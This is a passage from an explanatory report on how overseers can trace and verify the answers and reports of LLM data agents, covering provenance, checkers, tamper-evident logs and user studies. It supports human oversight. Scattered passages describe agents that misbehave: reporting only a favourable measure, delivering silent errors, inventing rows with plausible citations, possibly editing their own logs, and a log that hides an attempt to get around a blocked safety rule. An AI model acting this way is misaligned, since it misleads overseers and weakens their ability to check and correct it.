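The scoring exaggerates the "reasoning gap" that Wei and colleagues report in models. If the reference answer contains an inference link and the model's answer has none, the model gets 0 for inference, even if it cited the right sentence and labeled the link as compression. The answer in the prompt's only worked example also has no inference link. The low scores for GPT-5 and Gemini may therefore partly reflect unfamiliarity with the labels, which GenProve was trained to use.

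The inference label is also too broad for summaries of data. The total of 7 for the North follows with certainty from the rows, but it could count as an inference because no row contains it. "Driven by Birch" could get the same label, although it is a guess about a cause. An overseer would need to know which inferences software can prove and which only sound plausible.

### Guaranteed links without guaranteed support

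Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, distinguishes between linking every sentence in a summary to a specific piece of source text and ensuring that this text supports the sentence. Citation systems often blur the two. Guan's system, CAMS, guarantees the link but only makes support more likely.

CAMS summarizes several news articles about the same event:

1. A model splits each article into short claims and copies a supporting quotation for each.
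2. Ordinary software finds the quotation in the article and stores its position. It drops the claim if it finds no close match.
3. The system groups claims from different articles that have the same meaning and flags contradictions.
4. It selects the most important groups, and a model turns them into sentences, each ending with the labels of the groups it used.
5. Other models check each sentence against the stored quotations. The system tries to repair a sentence that fails and deletes it if the repair doesn't work.

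The software stores the positions and rejects sentences without valid labels, so every sentence has a link even if all the models perform badly. But the linked passage may not support the sentence, for example because the model misread the passage it quoted or the system grouped two claims that differ slightly.

Three annotators judged 255 claims from CAMS and found that the cited text fully supported 89% of them. The figure was 82% for an earlier method that selects source passages before writing, and 68% for a model that summarized the articles directly and cited whole passages. The annotators saw only the cited text, so an unsupported claim could still be true. They needed 9 seconds per claim with CAMS and 31 with whole passages. But a CAMS summary cost about eight times as much as a direct one and took 75 seconds instead of 10.

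CAMS was also better than the earlier method at finding evidence spread over several articles. For 450 statements with support in at least two articles, it found 64% of the supporting sources, compared with 38% for the earlier method. The improvement came from grouping the claims, since CAMS found only 31% without it.

This is good evidence that links can make a summary quicker to check. It also shows that a guaranteed link doesn't ensure that the cited text supports the claim, since about one claim in nine was not fully supported by the text it cited.

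### Turning claims into queries

Software can split a summary of a database into claims and run a query to test each one. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (2018) describes a tool that assigns probabilities to the SQL queries a claim might correspond to, because the wording rarely identifies a single query. A query's result can also match the number in the text by coincidence. For example, "Four violations in 2025" matches both Alder's total and the total for the whole North. *Scrutinizer* (2020) separates explicit claims, which state a value, from general ones, which are harder to check because their language is ambiguous. It aims to reduce the time experts spend checking both.

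Evergreen, by Lee and colleagues, applies the idea to summaries that a language model writes from thousands of reviews or customer-service conversations. A model first splits the summary into claims and replaces words like "they" with names. Then, in a separate call for each claim, a model writes a query that combines ordinary operations with semantic ones. To check "all locations have multiple complaints about poor service", the query has a model label each review, counts the complaints at each location and tests whether every count is at least two.

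Evergreen also returns the rows behind its verdict, using an extension of how-provenance with one symbol for rows that meet a condition and another for rows that don't. One review is enough to prove that some customers liked the chicken salad, but Evergreen has to cite every review to prove that none mentions vegan food. It can save money by stopping after a random sample, but the verdict is then statistical and the citations cover only the sample.

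Lee and colleagues tested Evergreen on 32 claims, half of them false. With Claude Opus 4.6, it had an F1 score of 0.94. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that were flagged. This cost about $5 per claim, or $16 without their optimizations. With a cheaper model, Evergreen scored 0.87 for 18 cents per claim. The best competing method scored 0.83 for $1.29.

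These results are impressive, but the test left out much of what makes summaries difficult. The researchers defined vague words themselves, for example "common" as at least 10%. They also adapted some of the claims and wrote others. The claims were limited to statements that some, all, or a certain number or share of the rows meet a condition, statements that a group has a certain rank, and combinations of these, so they included nothing like "driven by Birch."

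Results are much worse in *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 53,368 claims about 80 databases, with an average of 4.6 million records behind each claim. The model has to decide whether the database supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't contain enough information. More than half of the 30 models tested scored below 55%, while random guessing would score about 33%. Stronger models have appeared since, and some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong because it takes its reference answers from BIRD, where Jin, Choi and colleagues found many errors.

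ClaimDB is useful here mainly because it includes claims that no query can settle, such as opinions, what-if statements and claims about things the database doesn't cover. One example is the claim that a certain town has "the most nurturing learning environment". Theologitis and colleagues found that models had trouble answering that the data couldn't settle such claims. A checker with the same weakness might make the same unstated choice as the model that wrote the summary, compiling "safety worsened in the North" into a comparison of 4 with 7 and marking the whole claim as verified.

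Checking the text directly doesn't give a reliable result either. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.20 on one set and 0.11 on another, or 0.34 and 0.28 by a more lenient measure. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a manual review of 216 error marks made by language models, partly on texts written from data. About half were right. The wrong ones included flags on harmless rounding and a false claim that wind speed measurements were missing.

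### Limiting or labelling what the model adds

Another remedy is to restrict what the model can write. With claim-locked reporting, where software writes the numbers and the direction of each change, the summary could read "Violations in the North rose from 4 to 7, with an increase of 6 at Birch and a decrease of 3 at Alder." Every part of this sentence can be traced to a query. But the summary no longer includes the words "worsened" and "driven by", so the manager has to interpret the numbers.

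Many people want a report to go further than this. *T2R-bench* (2025), a benchmark for reports written from industrial tables, prompts models to base their conclusions solely on the data but also to make specific suggestions. A suggestion such as "send a second inspector to Birch" can't follow from the rows alone.

A system can keep such statements and label them. *Structured Composition of Verifiable Atomic Insights for Table-to-Report Generation* (Lin, Liu and Tang, 2026) describes ComInsight, which builds reports from small findings that each have their own SQL query. ComInsight treats any causal link between findings as a hypothesis. It keeps the link only if a language model rates it plausible and a Granger test is significant. A Granger test checks whether past values of one series help to predict another.

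That is a stricter standard than most models apply when they write "driven by", but meeting it still doesn't prove a cause, because a third factor can produce the same pattern. The inspectorate also has only two years of data, too little for the test. The best label for "driven by Birch" would be "possible explanation, not tested", next to the exact statement that Birch accounts for the whole increase.

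### What the summary leaves out

Suppose the model's entire report is "Violations at Alder fell from 4 to 1." The numbers match the database, the query is right, and the sources fully support the sentence. But a manager who reads only this will think the North is improving.

None of the remedies so far would catch omissions, because each one checks only whether the statements in the text have support. Wei and colleagues warn that correct links can create a "false sense of completeness", because a model may cite good evidence and leave out evidence against its conclusion.

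Stricter checks can make omissions worse. When Guan applied the repair-and-delete step from CAMS to the direct summaries, the summaries' score for factual support rose from 0.75 to 0.79, but their coverage of the important content fell from 0.66 to 0.49. *DataSTORM* (2026), a system that writes reports from large databases, prompts its model to rewrite or remove any sentence that goes beyond its cited evidence. If a draft said "Alder improved but Birch got worse" and cited only Alder's rows, deleting the words about Birch would be a valid correction.

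Measured omission rates are high. Guan tested how summaries handle news articles that contradict each other, for example on the number of deaths. Direct summaries presented both sides of only 18% of the contradictions and typically gave a single figure. CAMS presented both sides of 61%. Lin, Liu and Tang found that in reports on tables, GPT-5.5 alone covered about 50% of the key points in T2R-bench and ComInsight covered about 74%. On hospital records from another benchmark, ComInsight's findings supported only 41% of the facts on a checklist.

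The reason for ComInsight's gain is less clear. Lin, Liu and Tang report the same overall score, 64.61%, for GPT-5.5 alone and for GPT-5.5 with the individual findings but without the step that combines them. Taken at face value, these scores mean the findings and their queries added nothing by themselves. ComInsight also discards about 85% of its findings as uninteresting before it writes. Any summary has to leave some things out, but readers can't tell from links on the remaining 15% whether the selection was fair.

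To detect an omission, a checker needs a list of what the report should contain, and the list has to come from somewhere other than the report. Benchmarks have such lists because someone prepared them in advance. For a claim about one site, software could build a simple list by running the same comparison for every other site. But an ordinary query that groups Inspections by site and year would still miss Cedar's gap, because a group with no rows doesn't appear in the result. The query has to start from all the combinations that should exist:

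```sql
SELECT Sites.site, years.year, SUM(violations)
FROM Sites
CROSS JOIN (VALUES (2025), (2026)) AS years(year)
LEFT JOIN Inspections
  ON Inspections.site = Sites.site AND Inspections.year = years.year
GROUP BY Sites.site, years.year;
```

CROSS JOIN pairs every site with both years, and LEFT JOIN keeps a pair even if no inspection matches it. The result has six rows, and the one for Cedar in 2025 has an empty total. A checker could compare these rows with the summary and report that the summary omits Cedar and that the data can't show whether Cedar improved.

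This check finds only the gaps that its designer thought of. It would miss a third site in the North if nobody had entered it in Sites. It also can't show whether an omission is misleading, because that depends on what the manager asked. The summary was right to leave out Cedar if the question was about the North, but a manager asking about the whole inspectorate needed to know that the South has no figure for 2025.

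## Answers built in many steps by data agents

A sentence in a data agent's report may depend on a table that the agent computed from another table, which came from the stored rows. To trace the sentence back to those rows, an overseer needs a record of every step.

### How links combine

Suppose the agent first saves the sites that had violations in 2026 as a new table, with row a1 for Alder, a2 for Birch and a3 for Cedar. It then joins this table to Sites to list the regions. In the second query, North has the polynomial a1·s1 + a2·s2. The first query gives a1 the provenance i2 and a2 the provenance i4. Substituting these gives i2·s1 + i4·s2, the same polynomial that a single query would give. This substitution works for any chain of positive queries because of a result that Green and colleagues proved.

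Suppose a language model writes the new table after reading all five inspections in one call. The safe lineage of each row is then all five inspections, so the lineage of North grows from four rows to seven (i1 to i5, s1 and s2). Every later result that uses the table inherits this wider lineage, and no later query can narrow it. If the model reads one inspection per call instead, the lineage of North stays at four rows. A system can therefore keep most of its links exact by giving the model as little as possible in each call and leaving the rest of the work to the database.

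Substitution also misses the agent's decisions about what to do next. If the agent finds that Birch had the most violations in 2026 and then queries all inspections at Birch, the result has the lineage {i3, i4}. But if the inspector at Cedar had found 8 violations instead of 2, the agent would probably have queried Cedar instead. The choice of Birch therefore depended on i5, which is not in the lineage. The agent could avoid this gap by writing one query that finds the site with the most violations and retrieves its inspections.

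Errors from different steps also combine. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an agent that reviews scientific papers and logs its evidence as it reads. Two people checked 120 of its comments. The log supported 98.3% of them, but only 87.2% of the cited log entries were faithful to the paper under review, and 84.2% of the comments passed both tests. Checking the comments against the log alone would have found almost nothing wrong. In some failures, the agent had read a number from the wrong row or column of a table.

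### Data received and data that mattered

The World Wide Web Consortium published W3C PROV, a general model for provenance records, in 2013. Its relation "used" means that an activity consumed something, such as a query result. Wang and colleagues keep this relation in their survey of agent records but add a stricter one, "depend-on". A step depends on an item if removing or replacing the item would have changed the step's inputs or behavior. They note that a step "may consume ten artifacts and depend on one."

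| Relation | Closest match in W3C PROV | How to establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use: the step received the item | used | The running software logs it |
| Depend-on: the item changed what the step did | used, which is weaker | Rerun the step without the item, or track the flow of information |
| Derive: one text or table is a transformation of another | wasDerivedFrom | Compare the two, or take the agent's word |
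| Support: the item justifies a claim | None | Have a person or model read both |

A claim in an agent's report can depend on an item that doesn't support it. For example, a false note in the agent's memory can cause the agent to run a query without justifying anything in the report. The survey therefore marks some connections only as candidates, meaning that content could have flowed from an item to a claim but nobody has judged whether the item supports the claim.

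"Derive" links can form a chain, but a step doesn't always depend on everything earlier in the chain. The North's total of 7 depends on i2, and the agent's decision to look more closely at the North depends on the totals. Yet without i2, the North would still have had 6 violations against the South's 2, and the agent would have made the same decision. Finding out what a decision depended on can require rerunning the agent from that point, so an overseer can realistically do this for only a few suspicious steps.

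A record of evidence alone also omits discarded work. Suppose the agent compared five measures of safety, found that four had improved and reported only the fifth. Every link from the report would be correct, but the overseer would need the full trace to find the other four measures. Wang and colleagues point out that two runs look identical in such a record if they reach the same claims from the same evidence, even if the agent took different steps. None of the benchmarks in the survey's catalog tests a complete chain of this kind, so the evidence on current systems covers only parts of it.

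### Right answers from wrong computations

An overseer can use a trace to check whether the recorded computation supports the answer, even when the answer is right by chance, as it was when the query for regions left out the year.

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) sets seven conditions for a sound trace. The trace must show the computation explicitly, in a form software can run, and use only tables and columns that exist. The operations must match the request, and rerunning them on the same data must give the same result. The answer must follow from that result, and a reviewer must be able to inspect the whole computation.

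To make this easier to check, they have the model write an execution contract before the query. For the total in the North, the contract would list the two tables, the join on site, the conditions on region and year, and the sum of violations. Software can then reject a query that lacks the condition on the year, unless the model also left that condition out of the contract.

In their test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered 100 BIRD questions under three sets of instructions. Software checked each query's operations against those in BIRD's reference query:

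| Instructions | Correct answers | Correct answers whose trace failed | Traces that passed | Passing traces with a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write SQL directly | 20 | 11 (55%) | 39 | 30 |
| Summarize the operations first | 22 | 13 (59%) | 43 | 34 |
| Write a contract first | 24 | 11 (46%) | 40 | 27 |

About half of the correct answers had a failed trace. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 55% is about 32% to 77%, so the test can't show which instructions are best. The checker also fails some valid queries because it doesn't recognize them as equivalent to the reference.

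The last column, calculated from the published figures, is more worrying for an overseer because 91 of the 122 traces that passed led to an answer that BIRD counts as wrong. Ambiguous questions and BIRD's own errors may explain some of these, but a pass from this checker is weak evidence that an answer is right.

### Checking each operation as it runs

A check after the run can't stop an early mistake from spreading to later steps. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, a system that checks an agent's operations during the run. The agent uses eight types of operation, including loading a file, inspecting a column, running SQL and running Python code. For SQL and Python, it has to declare the input tables and name the output. If one query produces a table called T3 and a later query declares T3 as an input, the record links the two queries.

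RADAR compares each query with what the agent has already observed. Suppose the agent has listed every value in the region column, found only North and South, and then misspells "North" in a filter. RADAR rejects the query and returns the two real values, so the agent doesn't get an empty result and conclude that the region has no violations. If the agent has seen only a sample of the column, RADAR lets the query run, because the value in the filter might appear in the rest.

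The check also stops some joins that have no condition for pairing rows. In one test task, an agent without the check was supposed to put two top-five rankings side by side. Instead, it paired every entry in one with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table with 25 rows.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly reviews its own plan and results, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. Both systems used the same language model. In the runs that scored zero, they counted silent errors, meaning wrong results that the agent delivered without reporting a problem. DS-STAR made 405 and RADAR made 289. With RADAR's checks switched off, its count rose to 377, so the checks prevented many of these errors.

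The checks don't appear to make the system expensive. On KramaBench, a benchmark of 104 tasks over large collections of files, RADAR scored 0.723 and cost $1.16 in total. The best competing agent scored 0.532 and cost $6.38. Human experts scored 0.768.

Among delivered results, RADAR cut mistakes in transforming data from 12.4% to 3.7%, but cut mistakes in choosing which data to include only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A missing year or an unstated choice is harder for software to detect than a join with no condition, because the query is valid and the error is apparent only from the question.

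RADAR's declarations link whole tables. For an SQL step, database provenance could narrow the link to rows, but a Python step can do anything with its inputs, so the link usually has to stay at the table level.

### From a claim back to the file behind it

A long trace is hard to read from start to finish, and an overseer usually wants to start from a claim in the report. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns the trace into a graph to make this possible. Its software runs alongside the agent and copies its messages, commands and outputs. A language model then groups these records into pieces of work and adds links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". An overseer could start from the claim "violations in the North rose from 4 to 7" and follow links to the result table, then to the query that produced it and the original log entry.

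Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent cleaned an air quality dataset and reported the typical daily pattern. The graph connected the report to its tables and plot, and showed that the first script had crashed before the agent repaired it. In the other, the agent added a function to a software library, tested it, then added a check for missing inputs and tested again. In its final report, the agent mentioned one passing test run, while the graph showed which test covered which part of the function.

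These examples show what a reviewer could do with such a graph, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often its links are right or whether it helps people find errors. The copied records are reliable, but the links between them are a model's interpretation and may be incomplete or wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest taking more of the links from software that tracks tables and columns directly.

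### Tables that a model compiles

Sometimes the agent also builds the table that later steps query. Megagon Labs' *Stage-Audit* warns that a model can fill in a row from memory and attach a plausible citation. Database provenance will then trace later answers to that row as if it were a genuine record.

*Stage–Audit* (Shen, 2026) divides the work of building a table between two roles. A curator can add a row only by giving a web address and the place on the page that supports the row. An auditor can't change the table but records problems, such as missing rows or unclear categories. In an example about rivers that cross borders, the curator supplied 31 rows, and the auditor objected that there should be 33.

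On questions that required several Wikipedia pages, 51% of the pages chosen with Stage–Audit were relevant, compared with 36% with an ordinary prompt. The tables got slightly worse, with their F1 score for containing the right rows falling from 0.588 to 0.534. A model working only from memory scored 0.619. Part of the drop came from eight of the 51 questions, for which the auditor accepted no rows.

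A source for every row may be worth that loss, because an overseer can look up each source. But in this test the model still wrote the citations itself, as its prompt instructed. Shen acknowledges that requiring a source doesn't certify that a row is true.

### Who writes the record

An agent's own account of its work is weaker evidence than the database's log of the SQL, and Dutta and Moharir's experiment suggests that the difference matters. When the model summarized its operations before writing SQL, 83 of the 100 queries ran, but only 67 passed a check that the answer was consistent with both the query and the summary. When there was no summary to compare, every query that ran passed the check.

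The log also needs to be stored where the agent can't change it, since an agent that can run commands on a computer might be able to edit files there. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that makes and records each decision about the agent's tools on a separate machine, so the agent holds none of the keys.

Even an accurate log can omit information an overseer needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the returned data. They prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, if queries about victims require a supervisor's approval and the log has no field for approvals, recording more queries won't show whether the supervisor approved them.

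### Logs that reveal changes

The organization that runs the agent may have a reason to alter the log later. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by using hashes. A hash is a short code computed from some data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the code. In a hash chain, software computes each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash. With hashes shortened to four characters, a log might look like this:

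| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Total for the North in 2026: 7 | None | 4c1e |
| 2 | Total for the South in 2026: 2 | 4c1e | 91ab |
| 3 | Report sent to the manager | 91ab | d07f |

If someone changes the 7 to a 6, the contents of entry 1 no longer match its hash, 4c1e. If they also replace that hash, the new hash doesn't match the copy in entry 2. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later hash.

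Someone with full control of the log can do that. They can also delete the latest entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. In a test reported in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the software detected altered entries and forged signatures but not deletions from the end. The remedy is to regularly store the latest hash where the organization can't change it.

Digital signatures protect logs further, because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, while anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs above logs with only a hash chain because an outsider can verify a signed log without relying on the system that wrote it.

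This protection adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. That includes the time to check each call against safety rules and to write a signed, hash-chained record. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the difference. None of the agent-tracing systems that Wang and colleagues compared is reported to have such protection.

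Tamper-evident logs can also allow for privacy. The system in *aiAuthZ* can erase the stored contents of old entries without breaking the chain, because it computes the hashes from short codes that it keeps. But no chain can correct an entry that was wrong when the software recorded it, such as an incorrect total.

### Signed data and proofs of queries

The source data may need protection too. If the inspectorate signs every row when it publishes its tables, an overseer can confirm that i2 and i4 are genuine. But the signatures don't show whether any rows are missing. A dishonest operator could leave out i4, report a total of 1 for the North and support it with the valid signature on i2. To prevent this, the inspectorate can publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the whole database.

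If the overseer has access to the data and the database has kept the old row versions, the simplest check is to rerun the query. A cryptographic proof is useful when the overseer can't rerun it, for example because the tables name victims. The operator runs the query and produces a proof that the result is correct for the committed data, which the overseer can check without receiving the tables.

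Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues (2026) built such a system, TruthTable, which supports 17 of the 22 TPC-H queries. On a database of a million rows, it took an average of 55 seconds to produce a proof and 32 milliseconds to check one. The average proof was 24 kilobytes.

The technique has become more practical. According to *IntegriDB Verifiable SQL for Outsourced Databases*, an earlier system supported 12 of the 22 queries and took 6,422 seconds (nearly two hours) to prove one of them. That test used a table with six million rows, so the times aren't directly comparable. *VerfGraph* (2026) reports a similar pattern for queries on networks of linked records. Proofs take longer to produce as the data grows, but checking them still takes only milliseconds.

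A small proof can show that a total over a million inspections is correct, which a handful of source rows can't. But the proof doesn't identify the rows behind the total, so it won't help an overseer find a typing error in one of them.

At 55 seconds each, proofs for a report based on 30 queries would take nearly half an hour of computing. They would show that the database answered each query correctly, but not that the agent had a good reason to run the query or described the result accurately.

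## What an overseer can and cannot check

An overseer who follows the links from an answer, finds nothing wrong and then relies on the answer is assuming four things:

1. The model being checked did not invent the link.
2. The linked data support the claim.
3. The overseer can tell whether they do.
4. The errors that matter leave a visible mark.

If all four hold, a clean check is a good reason to rely on the answer. Each is open to a serious objection.

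### Where the link comes from

The database, not the model, links the total of 7 to rows i2 and i4, but the model wrote the query that determines which rows count. If the query had excluded Birch, the total for the North in 2026 would be 1, with an exact link to i2 and s1. The model would in effect have selected its own evidence, as it does when it writes a citation.

The overseer can read this choice because the condition that excludes Birch is in the query text, whereas a citation comes with no such text. Once the query is fixed, the model can't add or drop a row. Exact provenance therefore confines the model's influence to the query, which the overseer has to check separately.

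This reply is weaker when a model draws the links, as in LEDGER, Kim and colleagues' tool for turning an agent's log into a graph. LEDGER also stores the model calls that built the graph, so a reviewer can distinguish a mistake by the agent from a mistake in the tracing. Kim and colleagues leave to future work whether LEDGER produces the same links when run twice on the same session.

### What counts as support

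Software can prove that the number in "Seven sites in the North had violations" came from certain rows, but whether those rows support the sentence depends on what the sentence means. Wang and colleagues use the term "attributable hallucination" for a claim that derives from a source that doesn't support it. The sentence about the North is an example, because the 7 comes from a genuine query result that doesn't support the claim.

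A system can avoid much of this problem by keeping its claims narrow, as in "The database records 7 violations in the North in 2026." For a claim like "Safety worsened in the North", someone has to judge whether the data support it.

### Whether people open the links

Most people don't check citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT any questions they liked and rate their trust in each answer. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some saw random citations taken from other people's questions. Software found the relevant citations by searching Google after ChatGPT had written the answer, so even those had played no part in producing it.

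Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, so much of the added trust came from seeing a link rather than from reading the source.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students' hover and click rates on references stayed below 25% for every chatbot. The sample is tiny, but the task should have encouraged students to check the references.

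People describe themselves as more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, in which about 95% said they verified answers some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. The researchers then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, in some cases with icons for sources that nobody could open. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average and that of wrong answers, such as advice to water a snake plant every day, 3.63. Adding the source icons didn't significantly change trust.

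The best evidence on whether sources help people find the right answer is a preregistered experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to real web pages, or both:

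| What Theta provided | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67% | 22% | 4.92 |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 32% | 5.43 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% | 5.47 |
| All three | 80% | 23% | 5.61 |

Sources therefore improved accuracy and raised confidence, including among people who were being misled. Chatbots usually explain their answers, and when Theta explained a wrong answer, participants with sources did about as badly as those who saw only the answer.

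Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source were correct 37% of the time and accepted the wrong answer the other 63%. Those who had sources but didn't open them were correct 24% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so more careful people may account for part of the difference.

There is little evidence that a professional overseer with a link to the exact cells would do much better than these users. It is plausible, because these were ordinary users with little at stake, who had to search whole web pages for the relevant passage. But in the SymGen study, links to exact values made checking faster without helping people find more errors, and the people who rated BLIP's evidence as useful weren't looking for errors.

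A system can at least make checking easier. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred an excerpt from the source to a link alone. The display could show i2 and i4 under the sentence that gives the total of 7.

### What it takes to read a query

Even people who know SQL often accept a wrong query. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 20 analysts and graduate students 12 questions each. Half wrote the SQL by hand. The others used a commercial system in which GPT-4o wrote a query they could read and edit before running it.

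The group with the model took 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for the group that wrote its own SQL. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance. One participant's system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and without that person the model group's score was 50%. The model, GPT-4o, is also old now. On the other hand, every question came with a hint that named the relevant columns, so ordinary questions might have been harder.

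Of the model group's 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. For the question "How many authors are named Adam?", four of the ten people in this group submitted a query that also counted authors with the surname Adams, which gave 39 instead of 21. In think-aloud recordings, participants' positive remarks about a result didn't reliably predict whether it was right.

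Newer models are much better at repairing SQL, but the people using them may not understand the repairs. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people long queries that contained errors, with a description of what each query should do. Participants ranged from beginners to people with more than six years of SQL experience, and had 20 minutes per query. With ChatGPT, they finished 32 of 43 attempts, and 23 of the repairs were correct. With only a search engine, they finished 5 of 16, and one was correct.

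GPT-5.4 repaired these queries correctly 90% to 100% of the time on its own, so the people who used ChatGPT did worse than the model alone, possibly because they often gave it too little information. Of 60 prompts that involved SQL, 33 included neither the task description nor any details of the database. Some participants left these out deliberately because they wanted a hint rather than a solution. When the researchers tested participants' understanding afterwards, 17 of 28 answers were correct.

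An overseer who approves a repair without understanding it isn't an independent check on the model. A restatement in words may be enough to understand a simple query, but for long queries an organization needs someone who can read SQL well and has time to do it. Participants in Sullivan and colleagues' study spent a median of 5.5 minutes per query just working out what the query and the task were about.

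### Errors that leave no mark

Even a careful, expert overseer can miss an error if the link looks the same with or without it. The table shows how eight errors can be detected, if at all, with three kinds of link. "Automatic" means software can detect the error, "reader" means a careful reader can, and "hidden" means the link gives no sign of it.

| Error | Number tied to a stored value | Link to the source rows | Query text and log |
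| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misquoted number: the model writes 8, not 7 | Automatic | Reader | Reader |
| Wrong row: the model gives Alder's figure as Birch's | Reader, if the display describes the value | Reader | Reader |
| Wrong query: the year is missing, so the total is 11 | Hidden | Reader, if there are few rows | Reader |
| Silent choice: the average is 2.6 or 2.5 | Hidden | Hidden | Reader who thinks of the other average |
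| Outdated data: a clerk has since corrected i4 | Hidden | Automatic, if the database keeps old rows | Automatic, if software reruns the query |
| Omitted rows: the join drops an inspection filed under "Brich" | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Unsupported inference: "driven by Birch" | Hidden | Reader | Reader |
| False source data: the inspector wrote 6, not 9 | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The table leaves out citations that the model writes, because they may not lead to the data behind the answer at all.

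Software can detect only two of the eight errors, both by comparing one stored value with another. For most of the others, the overseer has to notice that something is wrong, and people often miss even a plain contradiction. In the Theta experiment, one wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself like this, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

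Extra checks can expose some of the hidden errors. A query that lists inspections without a matching site would find "Brich". Computing both averages would reveal the undisclosed choice between them, and comparing a sample of rows with the inspectors' original reports could reveal the false 6. But these checks go beyond following the links, and the overseer has to know to run them. An interface that marks an answer as "traced to source" should therefore also list the errors that tracing can't detect.

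Gaps in an agent's log can be just as hard to notice. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows an agent querying customer records and sending an email, but omits that a safety rule had blocked an earlier version. An overseer can't tell from the log alone whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get around the rule.

### Automated checkers

Software can follow every link without fatigue. If it uses only fixed rules, such as comparing the 7 in a sentence with the 7 in a stored result, it also avoids the model's misunderstandings. But fixed rules can't determine whether "worsened" is a fair description, so software that checks meaning usually relies on a language model itself.

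Such a checker can be quite accurate when it runs its own test queries instead of just reading. In their study of benchmark errors, Jin and colleagues used an AI reviewer built on OpenAI's o3 model. For each question and human-written query, it could test queries on the database for up to 30 rounds before giving its verdict. SQL experts then checked every problem it reported. The reviewer was correct on about 83% of the examples it flagged in BIRD and 89% of those it flagged in Spider 2.0-Snow. It also found about 86% of the 161 errors that another team's experts had reported in BIRD.

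In one case, a query was supposed to find weather data near a point, but its author had swapped the latitude and longitude. A person could easily overlook this because the numbers look equally plausible in either order.

People had written those queries, so this test doesn't show how well a model catches other models' errors. Suppose a model writes a wrong query for 20% of questions and a checker misses 20% of wrong queries. If their mistakes are independent, the checker approves a wrong query for 4% of all questions. But if half of the wrong queries come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it misses all of those and still misses 20% of the rest, which raises the figure to 12%.

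How much models share such mistakes is uncertain. Richardson's results suggest that a related model isn't always a worse judge, because GPT-4o judged queries written by the smaller GPT-4o-mini about as well as Claude did. But GPT-4o-mini judged its own queries poorly.

An organization can measure the problem by having people check a random sample of the answers the checker approved. Reviewing only flagged answers would never reveal a shared mistake. In the 12% example, if the checker raises no false alarms, a sample of 50 approved queries would contain six or seven wrong ones on average.

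### When the overseer can't see the rows

Some overseers may not see the data. Suppose the inspection records contain notes that name injured workers, and only a few officials may read them. An outside auditor can still compare the manager's question with the query, which usually contains column names and conditions but no personal details. The auditor can also check that the number in the sentence matches the stored result, and ask how many rows went into it. A cryptographic proof can show that the query ran correctly on the data the inspectorate committed to.

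An auditor can also use the log for other checks. For example, Nian and colleagues describe a rule that bars an agent from contacting an outside network after reading protected data unless it has first removed the sensitive parts. An auditor can check this without reading the data if the log records what kind of data the agent read, whether it removed the sensitive parts, and which outside calls it made.

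The auditor can't check whether the 6 in i4 matches the inspector's report, or whether a model correctly read a note about a fire risk. An official with access could check the rows and mark each one as trusted or not. For a positive query, the auditor could then put those marks into the how-provenance expression and find out whether the answer can be derived from trusted rows alone, without seeing the rows' contents. This only works if the auditor trusts the official.

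The system would also have to hide the expression for a total, because that expression contains the individual values. Even then, an auditor who learns that the North's total is 7 with i4 and 1 without it can work out that i4 contains a 6. A total from a single row also reveals that row's value, as it would for the South, which had only one inspection in 2026. The system could refuse to show totals for very small groups, but an overseer would have the best chance of spotting a mistake in those groups.

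### Legal duties to keep records

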